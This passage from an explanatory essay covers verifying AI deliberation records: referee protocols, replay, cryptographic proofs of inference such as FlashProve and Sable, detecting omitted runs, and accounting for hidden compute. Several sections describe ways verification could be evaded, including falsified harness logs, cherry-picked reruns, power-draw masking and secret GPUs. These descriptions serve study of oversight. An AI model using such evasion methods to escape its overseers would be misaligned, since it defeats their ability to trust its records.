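2. The referee compares the digests and finds the first difference, say at token 412.
3. Each side lists digests of the inputs and outputs of every operation that produced token 412. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree, such as one multiplication of two grids of numbers.
4. If the two sides used different weights in that operation, each must supply an inclusion proof that its weights belong to the committed model. Only the honest side can do so.
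5. If the inputs were the same, the referee repeats the operation and sees whose output is correct.

Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. Even in a text of a billion tokens, the referee could find the first different token in 30 rounds by halving the disputed stretch each time. The method is also practical enough for business use. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one company's product uses an earlier protocol of this kind to encourage competing parties to tell the truth.

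The result is reliable only if at least one side is honest. If every side lies, the referee will still accept one of the false outputs, and if they all tell the same lie, there is no dispute to settle. An honest challenge is more likely when a deliberation is controversial, because opponents of its conclusion have a reason to pay for a replay. They should use their own computers, since two parties who rent machines from the same data centre could both be affected by the same fault.

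The method also requires honest parties to get identical results. *TAO* (2025) relaxes this by setting a permitted error for each type of operation. The parties look for the first operation where their results differ by more than the permitted error. A calculated limit on rounding errors or a committee's vote then determines who is right.

### Who can run the check

Whoever replays the record needs the weights, the seed and everything the model read. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't use DiFR on a model whose provider keeps the weights secret. Many providers of closed models also withhold the seed or the hidden reasoning. The model reads that reasoning before writing its answer, so a checker who has only a summary of it can't reproduce the answer.

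Even small gaps in the context can look like cheating. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, scored relatively badly, probably largely because they wrapped users' messages in an older standard format. An operator should therefore publish the exact text the model received, including any formatting the software added.

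Supporters of recomputation reply that a trusted auditor could hold the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes an isolated server that replays a model's outputs to detect anyone smuggling the weights out in ordinary-looking text. An auditor could use a similar server to check a deliberation, perhaps on the operator's premises so that the weights never left the building. The auditor would replay a sample of entries and publish a signed result. The operator should commit to the weights before the deliberation starts, so that the auditor can confirm that the weights it receives match the commitment.

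Alves and colleagues offer a way to keep prompts private as well. In their system, the operator encrypts each prompt and output, and several parties hold shares of the key, which they release only to attested hardware. The hardware decrypts the material, replays it and reports whether the output matches. However, this again requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

An auditor is a reasonable solution if the operator's critics help choose one, and several auditors would be better. But readers would still have to trust the auditors. With open weights, any university or newspaper that can afford the GPUs can do the replay itself. An operator who expects strong opposition therefore has a good reason to choose an open model, even if a closed one is somewhat more capable.

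## The case for cryptographic proofs of inference

Open weights don't help a reader without GPUs, and the owner of a closed model is unlikely to give its weights to strangers. A cryptographic proof of inference solves both problems. The operator does some extra computing to produce the proof and attaches it to entry 500. Anyone with an ordinary computer can then check that the committed model gives the recorded output on the recorded input. The reader doesn't need the weights and doesn't have to trust the operator, a chipmaker or an auditor.

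Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, argues that a proof is the only kind of evidence that relies on cryptographic assumptions alone and that anyone can check at any later time. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reaches a similar view by ruling out attestation, replays and referees for a company that keeps its weights secret and has to convince the public on its own.

Physical access to the servers doesn't help a forger either, because the proofs described below don't depend on a secret key inside a chip.

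The operator can also make the proofs after the deliberation ends, so that proving doesn't slow it down. Because the text already exists by then, the software can feed all of it through the model in one pass, as a checker does with DiFR.

### From weights to proof

The operator goes through four steps:

1. It commits to the weights before the deliberation starts.
2. It converts the model into one that uses only whole numbers, with an exact rule for every rounding.
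3. It runs the input and output through this integer model and keeps every intermediate number. This collection of numbers is the *trace*, and the operator commits to it too.
4. It proves that the trace follows the model's rules from the first token of the prompt to the last token of the output.

The second step is necessary because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. As the failed replays showed, ordinary models don't provide one, since their results can depend on the order of additions. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. The toy model's weights of 0.8 and −0.3 become 8 and −3 when written in tenths. With word counts of 1 and 2, the score is 8 × 1 − 3 × 2 = 2 tenths, or 0.2 as before. A weight of 0.84 would also become 8, so the conversion loses some detail. Sable, the system Solberg built, turns each weight into a whole number from −127 to 127 with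 a separate scale.

Solberg's trace from the third step contains about 600 billion numbers for a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters (another word for weights). The fourth step has to convince a reader that all of these numbers are right without showing them all.

Sable's arithmetic wraps around to 0 after 2,130,706,432, like the hours on a clock, because this makes the calculations fast. Two totals that differ by exactly 2,130,706,433 therefore look the same, and a forger might swap one for the other. Solberg prevents this by setting limits at every step that keep the totals too small to wrap around.

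### A sumcheck worked by hand

A language model spends most of its effort multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a checker confirm such a total without doing the whole sum. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 2, 5, 1 and 4, and the operator states that the products add up to 31. Two labels, x and y, mark the four positions:

| x | y | Input | Weight | Product |
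|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The formula 1 + x + 2y gives every number in the input column, and 2 + 3x − y gives every weight. (Any four numbers have a formula like this, though most need an extra term in xy.) The formulas also have values outside the table, for example at x = 4 and y = 2, and the protocol makes use of them:

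1. The operator multiplies the two formulas, adds the results for y = 0 and y = 1, and leaves x unknown. This gives 5 + 15x + 6x², which the operator sends to the checker. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 5 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 31.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 4. The operator's formula then gives 161.
3. The operator puts x = 4 into the two original formulas, multiplies them and sends the result, 70 + 23y − 2y². The checker tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 70 and 91, and confirms that they add up to 161.
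4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 2. The second formula gives 108.
5. At x = 4 and y = 2, the input formula gives 9 and the weight formula gives 12. Their product is 108, so the checker accepts the total.

If the operator lies and says the total is 32, it has to send a false formula in step 1, such as 5 + 16x + 6x², because the true one adds up to 31. At x = 4 the false formula gives 165 instead of 161. The operator then needs another false formula to match 165, such as 70 + 27y − 2y², which gives 116 at y = 2. But the checker's own multiplication still gives 108, which exposes the lie.

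These false formulas agree with the true ones only at x = 0 and y = 0, so the operator would escape detection only if the checker picked one of those values. Other false formulas could agree with the true ones at up to two values per round. Sable picks from about 2 × 10³⁷ possible values, so a forger has practically no chance of escaping detection.

With four products, the checker saves almost no work. But each round halves the number of products left to add, so a sum of 1,048,576 products takes 20 rounds. The checker then needs a single value from each of the two original formulas. A reader without the weights can't calculate the 12 in step 5, so the operator supplies it, along with a short proof that it agrees with the committed weights.

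A published proof has no checker present to pick the random values, so the operator's software hashes everything it has produced so far and uses the digest as the next value. An operator who dislikes a value can change the formula, but that changes the digest too. Solberg puts the chance of passing off a false statement at about 1 in 10³¹ for each hash a forger tries. Readers can repeat the hashing, so they can all check the same file whenever they like.

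### Lookup tables for the other steps

Sumcheck works for addition and multiplication, but a model also needs other functions, such as the exponential function used to turn raw scores into probabilities. Proof systems usually handle these with a table made in advance. A toy table might map 0 to 100, 1 to 37, 2 to 14 and 3 to 5. The operator must then prove that every input-output pair in the trace appears in the table.

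Multiplying the input by 1,000 and adding the output turns each pair into one number, so the table becomes 100, 1037, 2014 and 3005. Suppose the trace uses the second row twice and the fourth row once. The operator commits to the counts 0, 2, 0 and 1. A random number Z is then drawn, and the two sides of this equation have to match:

1/(Z − 1037) + 1/(Z − 1037) + 1/(Z − 3005) = 2/(Z − 1037) + 1/(Z − 3005)

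The left side comes from the trace and the right side from the table and the counts. If the operator had turned 1 into 40 somewhere, the left side would include 1/(Z − 1040). No row in the table produces that term, so no counts fixed before Z was drawn could make the two sides equal, except for an extremely unlikely value of Z.

Wrapping numbers create a loophole here as well. If the trace contained the same false pair exactly 2,130,706,433 times, those fractions would add zero to the sum. The 16,384-token trace has about 700 billion lookups, which is enough for this to happen. Solberg prevents it by checking the lookups in groups of at most about 1.07 billion.

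### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

zkLLM, a system from 2024, proved models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per inference. Its proofs took up only about 200 kilobytes. The following year, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, proved an inference of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, in under 25 seconds.

According to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), zkGPT is a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM deals with particular parts of the calculation, so neither handles a complete reply. The paper's own system covers every generated token. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, so a 1,000-token entry from Gemma 3 would take about 12 minutes. Checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

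Proofs used to take many orders of magnitude longer than inference, but *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that several groups have been narrowing the gap over the past two years. Two systems described in November 2026 handled much larger models or much longer texts than DeepProve.

### FlashProve

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) cites two reasons for building it: secret substitution by a routing service and tampering by an attacker. Anthropic's researchers worked with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, so the proofs take much less computation than its size suggests.

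Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that a single H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens a second when it handles 24 requests together, or about 17 a second when it handles one. At the faster rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. Before FlashProve, there had been just one proof of Maverick, which needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

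The proofs are also *zero-knowledge*, meaning they reveal nothing about the weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports the time and data required in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The operator takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A reader downloads 6.5 megabytes for the commitment and 18.78 megabytes for each proof. Checking a proof takes about 21 seconds on one processor thread.

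Generating the proofs still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, so entries that took one hour of GPU time to generate would take three to four days of GPU time to prove.

For a record of deliberation, the bigger problem is that a proof covers very little. Solberg, who compares the two systems in detail, explains that a proof checks only one token under FlashProve's default setting. Constantin, by contrast, describes each reply as coming with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The software takes up to 1,024 tokens of text and proves which next token the model assigns the highest probability. Always taking that token is called greedy choice.

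Proving a 1,000-token argument this way would take 1,000 proofs, which would occupy almost 19 gigabytes and, at nine seconds each, require about two and a half hours of GPU time. The method would still fail for entry 500, because Agent 3 wrote it at a temperature of 1, so the seed will sometimes have selected a token other than the most likely one. The operator could avoid this by running the entire deliberation greedily, but then every rerun would only replay the original.

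FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard than greedy choice, but it doesn't check whether the seed selected those tokens. A shortened reply also passes as a complete one, so the operator could cut off the end of agent 3's argument, where the agent admits that growth may slow.

The limit of 1,024 tokens is a further obstacle. Agent 3 read five earlier entries before it wrote entry 500, and at the average length of 1,000 tokens, those entries alone would be almost five times the limit. Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress", which is fair where deliberation is concerned.

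### Sable

Sable is better suited to long arguments, although Solberg tested it on smaller models. One proof covers the whole reply, including how the seed selected each token and whether the model stopped where it should have. On a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and 398 seconds to prove 16,384 tokens. Entry 500 and the five entries before it would be about 6,000 tokens, so a proof should take a little over two minutes and cost about ten cents at the GPU prices Solberg used. Solberg did not measure texts as long as 50,000 tokens, which an agent might read before writing.

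The operator can't choose the seed. Sable calculates it by hashing the weight commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings together with a random number from whoever sent the request. In a public deliberation, that number would have to come from someone other than the operator. Otherwise the operator could try many numbers and keep the output it liked best. Even with an outside number, the operator could withhold the result and ask for another number.

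Sable would also expose a secret instruction such as "go easy on the transfer". A proof applies to the full sequence of tokens that the model read, and the reader needs that sequence to check the proof. The proof would therefore fail unless the operator left the instruction in the record, where everyone could read it.

Sable's main drawback is that it isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a small random sample of numbers derived from the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the model. If half of the 1,048,576 entries in the example were model outputs, an operator who proved them all would have revealed enough to reconstruct the model before finishing 4% of them. For now, Sable is therefore suitable only for open models. For those, it still has an advantage over a replay, because a reader can check the proof on one processor core without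 a GPU.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | Three Qwen models (30 to 32 billion parameters) |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What one proof covers | One greedily chosen token, by default | Whole reply, with sampling and stopping |
| Keeps weights secret | Yes | No |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
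| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB | 106–477 MiB (111–500 MB) |
| Time to check on one thread or core | About 21 seconds | 19–56 seconds |

The two overhead figures have different baselines, so they are weak evidence that Sable has the lower overhead. Solberg compares a proof with running the integer model on Sable's own software, while the FlashProve team compares it with fast commercial-style serving on eight GPUs. In Solberg's own comparison, which adjusts for the number of parameters in use, FlashProve takes about as long as Sable on ordinary models. It is 6 to 11 times faster on models built like Maverick, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

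### Is the integer model the one people know?

Both systems prove statements about an integer model made from the original. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original on a set of Wikipedia articles and found that their most likely next tokens differed at 13.7% of positions. If both models wrote greedily from the same prompt, their texts would probably diverge within the first few sentences. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit original less often, at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

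The conversion seems to do little harm to the model's general ability. On two common tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. But the conversion could change how often a model answers "yes" to a hard moral question even if its test scores stay the same. To check for this, the operator could ask both versions a few hundred moral questions before the deliberation and publish how their answers differ.

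Song objects that companies don't serve integer models. If an operator generates entry 500 with the ordinary model and later tries to prove it with the integer one, the two may select different tokens, and then even an honest operator can't produce a proof. This is a serious problem for a company that has to serve millions of customers quickly. It is much less serious for a single planned deliberation, because the operator can run the integer model from the start. The proof then applies to the model that wrote the text, but the operator has to tell readers that this model differs slightly from the one they may have used.

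Even an honest operator may occasionally fail to produce a proof, because Sable's integer model is undefined when an intermediate number goes outside its permitted range, and the software then stops. If the weights are open, a sceptic with the hardware can repeat the calculation and confirm that this happened.

Song proposes to prove the ordinary calculation instead, allowing for rounding and checking random samples of the work, which would let the operator keep its usual software. But Song designed the system to catch companies that save money by substituting a cheaper model, and its default settings accept a reply even if just under half of the reply's tokens break the sampling rule. Song states that small changes to the output are outside the system's scope, yet an operator may be able to reverse a conclusion by adding only the word "not".

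### Is a secret model what its owner says it is?

With an open model, readers can check exactly what a commitment refers to. Anyone can download the weights, apply the published conversion and see whether the result matches the operator's commitment. Solberg stresses that the operator must never be the only source of the commitment, or of the tables and other constants that the checker uses. A university could calculate them once and publish them.

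If the model is secret, readers know only that some fixed set of weights produced the output. Suppose a company trains a special version of its model to favour the transfer to future generations, commits to that version and gives it the same name as its public product. Every proof would be valid, and the commitment would stop the company from changing the weights halfway through, but readers couldn't tell that they were the wrong weights from the start.

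Readers also can't assume that a large model produced the output. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a proof establishes that an output is consistent with the committed weights, but not how much computation went into it. This result doesn't apply to published weights, which the paper excludes from the attack. If the weights are secret, readers could again rely on an auditor, who would need to inspect them only once per model rather than for each entry.

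The operator could also use a single commitment for both its public product and the deliberation. Constantin mentions that independent evaluators could use proofs to confirm that a company serves the model they tested. If thousands of customers and several evaluators had received proofs under the same commitment, a specially trained version would be harder to hide, because they would all have been using it too. They might still miss a bias that appeared only on one moral question.

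A proof does not check the accuracy of tool results, whether the weights are open or secret. If the search tool had returned a false growth rate in entry 499, the proof for entry 500 would still correctly show that the model wrote its argument after reading that number.

### What FlashProve's machine-checked proofs cover

A proof of inference can be trusted only if the program that checks it is correct. Proof systems are complicated, and Claude's help in building FlashProve made its design harder for people to audit. The team therefore used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

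The Lean work establishes three properties of the protocol. An honest operator can produce a valid proof, a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement, and the proofs don't reveal the weights. The team also wrote a checking program in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the second property. Pogorelec reports that this program is slow and serves as a reference. The team wrote a faster one in C++ for everyday use, and the two programs gave the same result on every test proof.

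Nobody has proved that the faster C++ program always behaves like the Lean one. The team also doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. If the Lean version checked every position in a text but a bug made the C++ code skip the last one, the theorem would still be true, but a forger could get a false final token past the C++ program. Someone has to compare the versions by hand, and the team has published a visual tool to help.

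Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives similar advice about such claims in general. It says that Lean code carries an important signal, but that people should run some tests first if an AI wrote it.

The program that generates the proofs has no machine-checked guarantees. A bug in it could leak part of a secret model or prevent an honest operator from making a valid proof, but it couldn't make a correct checking program accept a false statement. A cautious reader could therefore check most entries with the fast program and the few that matter most, such as the conclusion, with the Lean program.

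## Can anything show that no run was left out?

A reader could check the proofs for all 20 published reruns with the Lean program and find every one valid, even if the operator had thrown away 47 other reruns that reached the opposite conclusion. Checking the 20 would not reveal the omission, because each of them is genuine.

A record can be incomplete in five ways, and the four approaches cope much better with some than with others:

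| Omission | Public logs | Attested hardware | Recomputation and proofs of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry deleted from the log | Catch it | Catches it | Catch it if a later entry read the deleted one |
| Log cut short at the end | Catch it if a witness has already signed for the lost entries | Catches it, with a counter the operator can't reset | Catch it sometimes |
| Entry never logged | Miss it | Catches it if the program logs every output | Catch it if a later entry read the missing one |
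| Whole run never declared | Miss it | Misses it on any other machine | Miss it |
| Text withheld on purpose | Show a gap, if a digest stands in for the text | Can confirm which rule removed the text | Fail for outsiders who lack the text |

### Entries missing from a run

Deletion is the easiest omission to catch. If the operator removes entry 612 after witnesses have signed for it, the next consistency proof fails. Emirdag adds sequence numbers, which must increase by exactly one with each record, and a checker must reject a chain with a gap.

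Removing entries from the end of the log leaves no gap, since entries 1 to 1,048,000 still form an unbroken sequence. To make such removals detectable, the operator can publish a signed tree head every ten minutes, even when nothing has changed. Then only entries newer than the last head can be removed without detection. The operator should also end each run with a closing statement that gives the number of entries and the reason for stopping, so that readers can treat any run without one as unfinished.

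A dishonest operator could keep an unwelcome conclusion out of the log by writing a false closing statement just before the conclusion would be recorded. A replay might expose this, because the coordinating agent would continue past the recorded stopping point. Sable's proofs check that the model ended each reply itself, but not that the coordinating agent requested no further replies.

An entry that never reaches the log is harder to detect. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with harnesses, the programs that call tools for a model and record its work. They gave one harness a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

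Reading the records carefully did not help much either. One AI examiner, asked whether records were faithful, rejected 7 of the 14 records that were missing a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest records. Another rejected 8 of the same 14, but also 11 of 14 honest records.

Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent's record shows an email but not the earlier attempt that a policy check blocked. In a deliberation, the equivalent would be a filter that rejects agent 3's first argument and logs only the second.

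Sequence numbers alone can't show that no run was left out. If the capture software assigns the numbers, a compromised version can drop an output and give its number to the next one, leaving no gap. Emirdag argues that a gap would expose suppression even if someone had compromised the software, but this is true only if something other than that software assigns the numbers.

Dai and colleagues had more success with a second record, in which a separate process logged everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 29 of 30 omissions. The experiment assumed an honest operator, however, and an operator who controls both records can falsify both. A copy held by somebody else can address this. The model's provider had its own copies of 708 calls, and all matched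 the second record exactly. Like signed outputs, this remedy works only when the operator rents its model from another company.

### Twenty genuine runs out of 67

Suppose the model reaches conclusion C with probability 0.3. The chance that 20 honest reruns all reach C is 0.3²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A reader who sees 20 out of 20 would infer that the model favours C very strongly. But an operator who keeps only the runs that reach C needs about 67 runs on average (20 ÷ 0.3) to collect 20. With 100 runs, the operator would have enough about 99% of the time.

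If p is the probability of C, honest agreement among n runs has probability pⁿ, while the dishonest operator needs n/p runs on average. As p falls, the honest probability collapses but the cost of cheating rises only slowly:

| Probability of C in one run | Chance that 20 honest runs all reach C | Average runs needed to collect 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 22 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 27,000 | 33 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 67 |
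| 0.1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 200 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 2,000 |

If a model reaches a conclusion once in a hundred runs, an operator with enough computing power could make that conclusion look unanimous by publishing only the runs that reach it. Every published entry could still be authentic, with a valid attestation, an exact replay and a proof of inference.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of signing or chaining by the operator can rule out omitted runs. Zhao's example concerns emails sent by an agent, but the argument also applies to runs. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the operator performed 20 runs and published them all, and in the other it performed 67 and published the same 20. The published files, signatures and tree heads are identical in both, so any test that reads only what was published must give the same verdict. A test that never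 makes a mistake can therefore only return "undecidable".

The proof does not apply if someone outside the operator's control has a record of every run. It also doesn't rule out catching the operator, because one authentic discarded run would show that the published set is incomplete. The leaked run would need the operator's signature, though. Otherwise, if the weights are open, a critic could produce an unwelcome run themselves and claim that the operator had hidden it.

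A rule that a conclusion counts only if it cites logged entries does not establish that the log contains everything the operator ran. Suppose the coordinator's conclusion cites 212 entries, and readers check an inclusion proof for each. Together with the digests of what the model read, these proofs can establish that everything the conclusion relied on was in the log. This stops an operator from supporting a conclusion with evidence nobody else can examine. But the operator could still leave out the 47 runs that disagreed with the conclusion. The rule doesn't require the conclusion to cite them, and readers can't notice that a citation is missing if they don't know the run exists.

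### Declaring runs before they start

The operator can make discarded runs visible by declaring every run in advance. Before starting, it would log the question, the exact starting prompt, the digest of the weights, an identifier for each planned rerun and a deadline. Each rerun would end with a closing statement that gives its conclusion or explains why it failed. If the operator declared 25 reruns and published 20 that reached C, readers would know that five were missing.

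Readers also need a rule for the five missing runs. A missing run isn't proof of dishonesty, because computers crash, but an operator allowed to blame any number of missing runs on crashes could discard any runs it wanted to. The safest rule is to count every missing run as a disagreement, which would make the result 20 agreements out of 25. An honest operator could avoid the penalty by restarting a failed run from its last logged entry.

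The list of declared runs has to cover every log. Emirdag's sequence numbers are separate for each agent, and nothing links one agent's chain to another's. The main run has a coordinator and ten other agents, so it would produce 11 chains. If the operator used a twelfth agent and withheld its whole chain, the other 11 would still have no gaps.

Declaration has a more serious weakness, which is that the operator can test seeds beforehand. It could secretly run seeds 1 to 67, note which 20 led to C, and then declare 20 reruns with those seeds. If the system repeats exactly and the tools return the same results, all 20 would reach C again, and the operator would publish every run it had declared. Declaration therefore needs seeds that the operator can neither choose nor predict.

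Even with unpredictable seeds, the operator could secretly try 50 wordings of the question, find one for which the model answers C 95% of the time, and declare only that one. A good defence is to let critics write some of the starting prompts, or to declare reruns with several wordings that both sides have agreed on.

### What happened when medicine tried it

Drug companies have had the same opportunity to discard unwelcome results. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company has to report all of its main trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including those it never publishes. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what appeared in medical journals.

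The files contained 74 trials, 31% of which had never appeared in a journal. The FDA considered 38 trials positive, and the companies published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and only three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all 74 positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

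This is strong evidence that selection can badly distort a set of mostly genuine results. The distortion came to light because the FDA receives each trial's plan before the trial starts, so a company can't hide that the trial exists.

Trial reporting has improved since journals began to require public registration in 2005 and a US law followed in 2007. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update under the same title, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Companies had reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% in the original study, but six of the 15 negative trials were still unpublished. Turner and colleagues caution that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement even without new rules.

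A rule requiring declaration also needs enforcement. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, only 36% of completed trials that began in 2007 had posted results in the main US register, although some of the others may have appeared in journals. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues report that the US government had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. The FDA gets complete files because a company that wants approval has to supply them. Readers of a deliberation could put similar pressure on the operator by ignoring any conclusion that came without a full list of runs.

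After a trial, researchers can also choose which of several outcomes to emphasise. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* describes ten negative antidepressant trials that became "positive" in print because the published versions left out or switched outcomes.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by the US government. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had declared their main outcome in a public register beforehand. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so nearly half might have reported success if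 they had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards.

Unpublished trials probably don't explain this change, because nearly all trials of this size are published. Other things may have changed around 2000, so the comparison can't show that registration caused the whole drop, but it is still a good reason to declare how readers should classify each conclusion. If 12 of 20 reruns support the transfer to future generations and the other eight support only a much weaker form of it, an operator could announce that all 20 agree. The declaration should state in advance whether a weaker form counts as C.

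The analogy with medicine does not hold for rehearsals. A company can hardly run a drug trial in secret, because a trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients and many doctors, but an operator could secretly rehearse a deliberation with a few GPUs and one employee.

### Counting the chips

Some researchers therefore look for evidence outside the record. Every run needs physical chips, electricity and time, so an outsider who could account for all of the operator's chips could limit the number of secret runs. Much of this work comes from people studying how countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements.

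*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that problem into declared and undeclared computing. Replays and similar methods can confirm that declared computing took place as described. To rule out undeclared computing, an inspector has to show that known data centres did nothing else and that no secret data centres exist.

For known data centres, Baker and colleagues propose *compute accounting*. The inspector measures how many hours the chips were active and compares this with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

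chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the software achieves. Suppose each of the 20 reruns should take 1,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, and the meters record 20,400 active chip-hours. Then 400 chip-hours are unexplained, which is less than half a run. But if the operator's software actually reached 60%, each rerun took 667 chip-hours. That leaves about 7,000 chip-hours unexplained, enough for ten hidden runs.

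Hiding ten runs would rarely be enough for an operator whose model reaches C 30% of the time, because the chance of getting at least 20 Cs in 30 runs is about 4 in 100,000. If the model reaches C 60% of the time, the chance is about 29%. An imperfect count can therefore rule out the worst frauds but not milder ones.

Utilisation is hard to estimate because it varies widely. Baker and colleagues report values from below 1% to around 90%. If the inspector assumes a high value, hiding work becomes harder, but an honest operator with slower software can't account for all its hours. To estimate utilisation for a deliberation, the inspector could replay one declared run on the same machines and time it.

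An operator can hide work from a power meter. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much. The energy needed for each operation depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for other work.

On Nvidia A100 GPUs, the worst-case hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's full-speed capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster format. A schedule designed to falsify the meter's reading hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. With the strictest extra checks, which included repeating the declared work under the same conditions, the worst case fell to 0.059 times capacity, which would be about six hidden reruns on a machine with room for 100.

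An inspector can also check the pattern of the current a GPU draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one GPU and recorded the current during permitted work. The system then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary text generation, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

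That result is less useful for deliberations than it looks, because a discarded rerun is also text generation and would look like the declared work. The probe easily distinguished a GPU generating text from an idle one, so it could help an inspector count the hours a GPU was busy. But the initial recordings must contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work, the system completely missed one kind of hidden training.

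Accounting for computing is much easier if the operator rents its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which a cloud company calculates how much computing each customer used and checks it against the hours billed. A university could publish the company's statement of the result with its deliberation. The statement would cover only that company, so it would not account for any runs the university made through an account elsewhere.

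### Chips that nobody is watching

The biggest gap is that a run could take place on a secret machine. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips ever made to the companies that own them. By its estimate, investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres, because a search can't reliably find small or scattered sites.

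There is some reason for optimism about verifying large projects. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would require new monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had inspected. Baker and colleagues expect verification to need sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers for the analysis. They warn that people will probably still be able to evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

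These plans are for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but a deliberation needs far less computation. Suppose the model uses 17 billion parameters for each token, as Llama 4 Maverick does, and reads 50,000 tokens before each of about 524,000 outputs. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, one run needs about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 26 days. The 47 discarded runs would therefore occupy fewer than four GPUs for a year, and no proposed inspection system could rule out the existence of four hidden GPUs.

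Whistleblowers could reveal runs that sensors miss. Baker and colleagues think programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers are simple enough to start soon. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people who might notice a violation, but discarding runs might take only one person, so the absence of a whistleblower is weak evidence that no runs were discarded.

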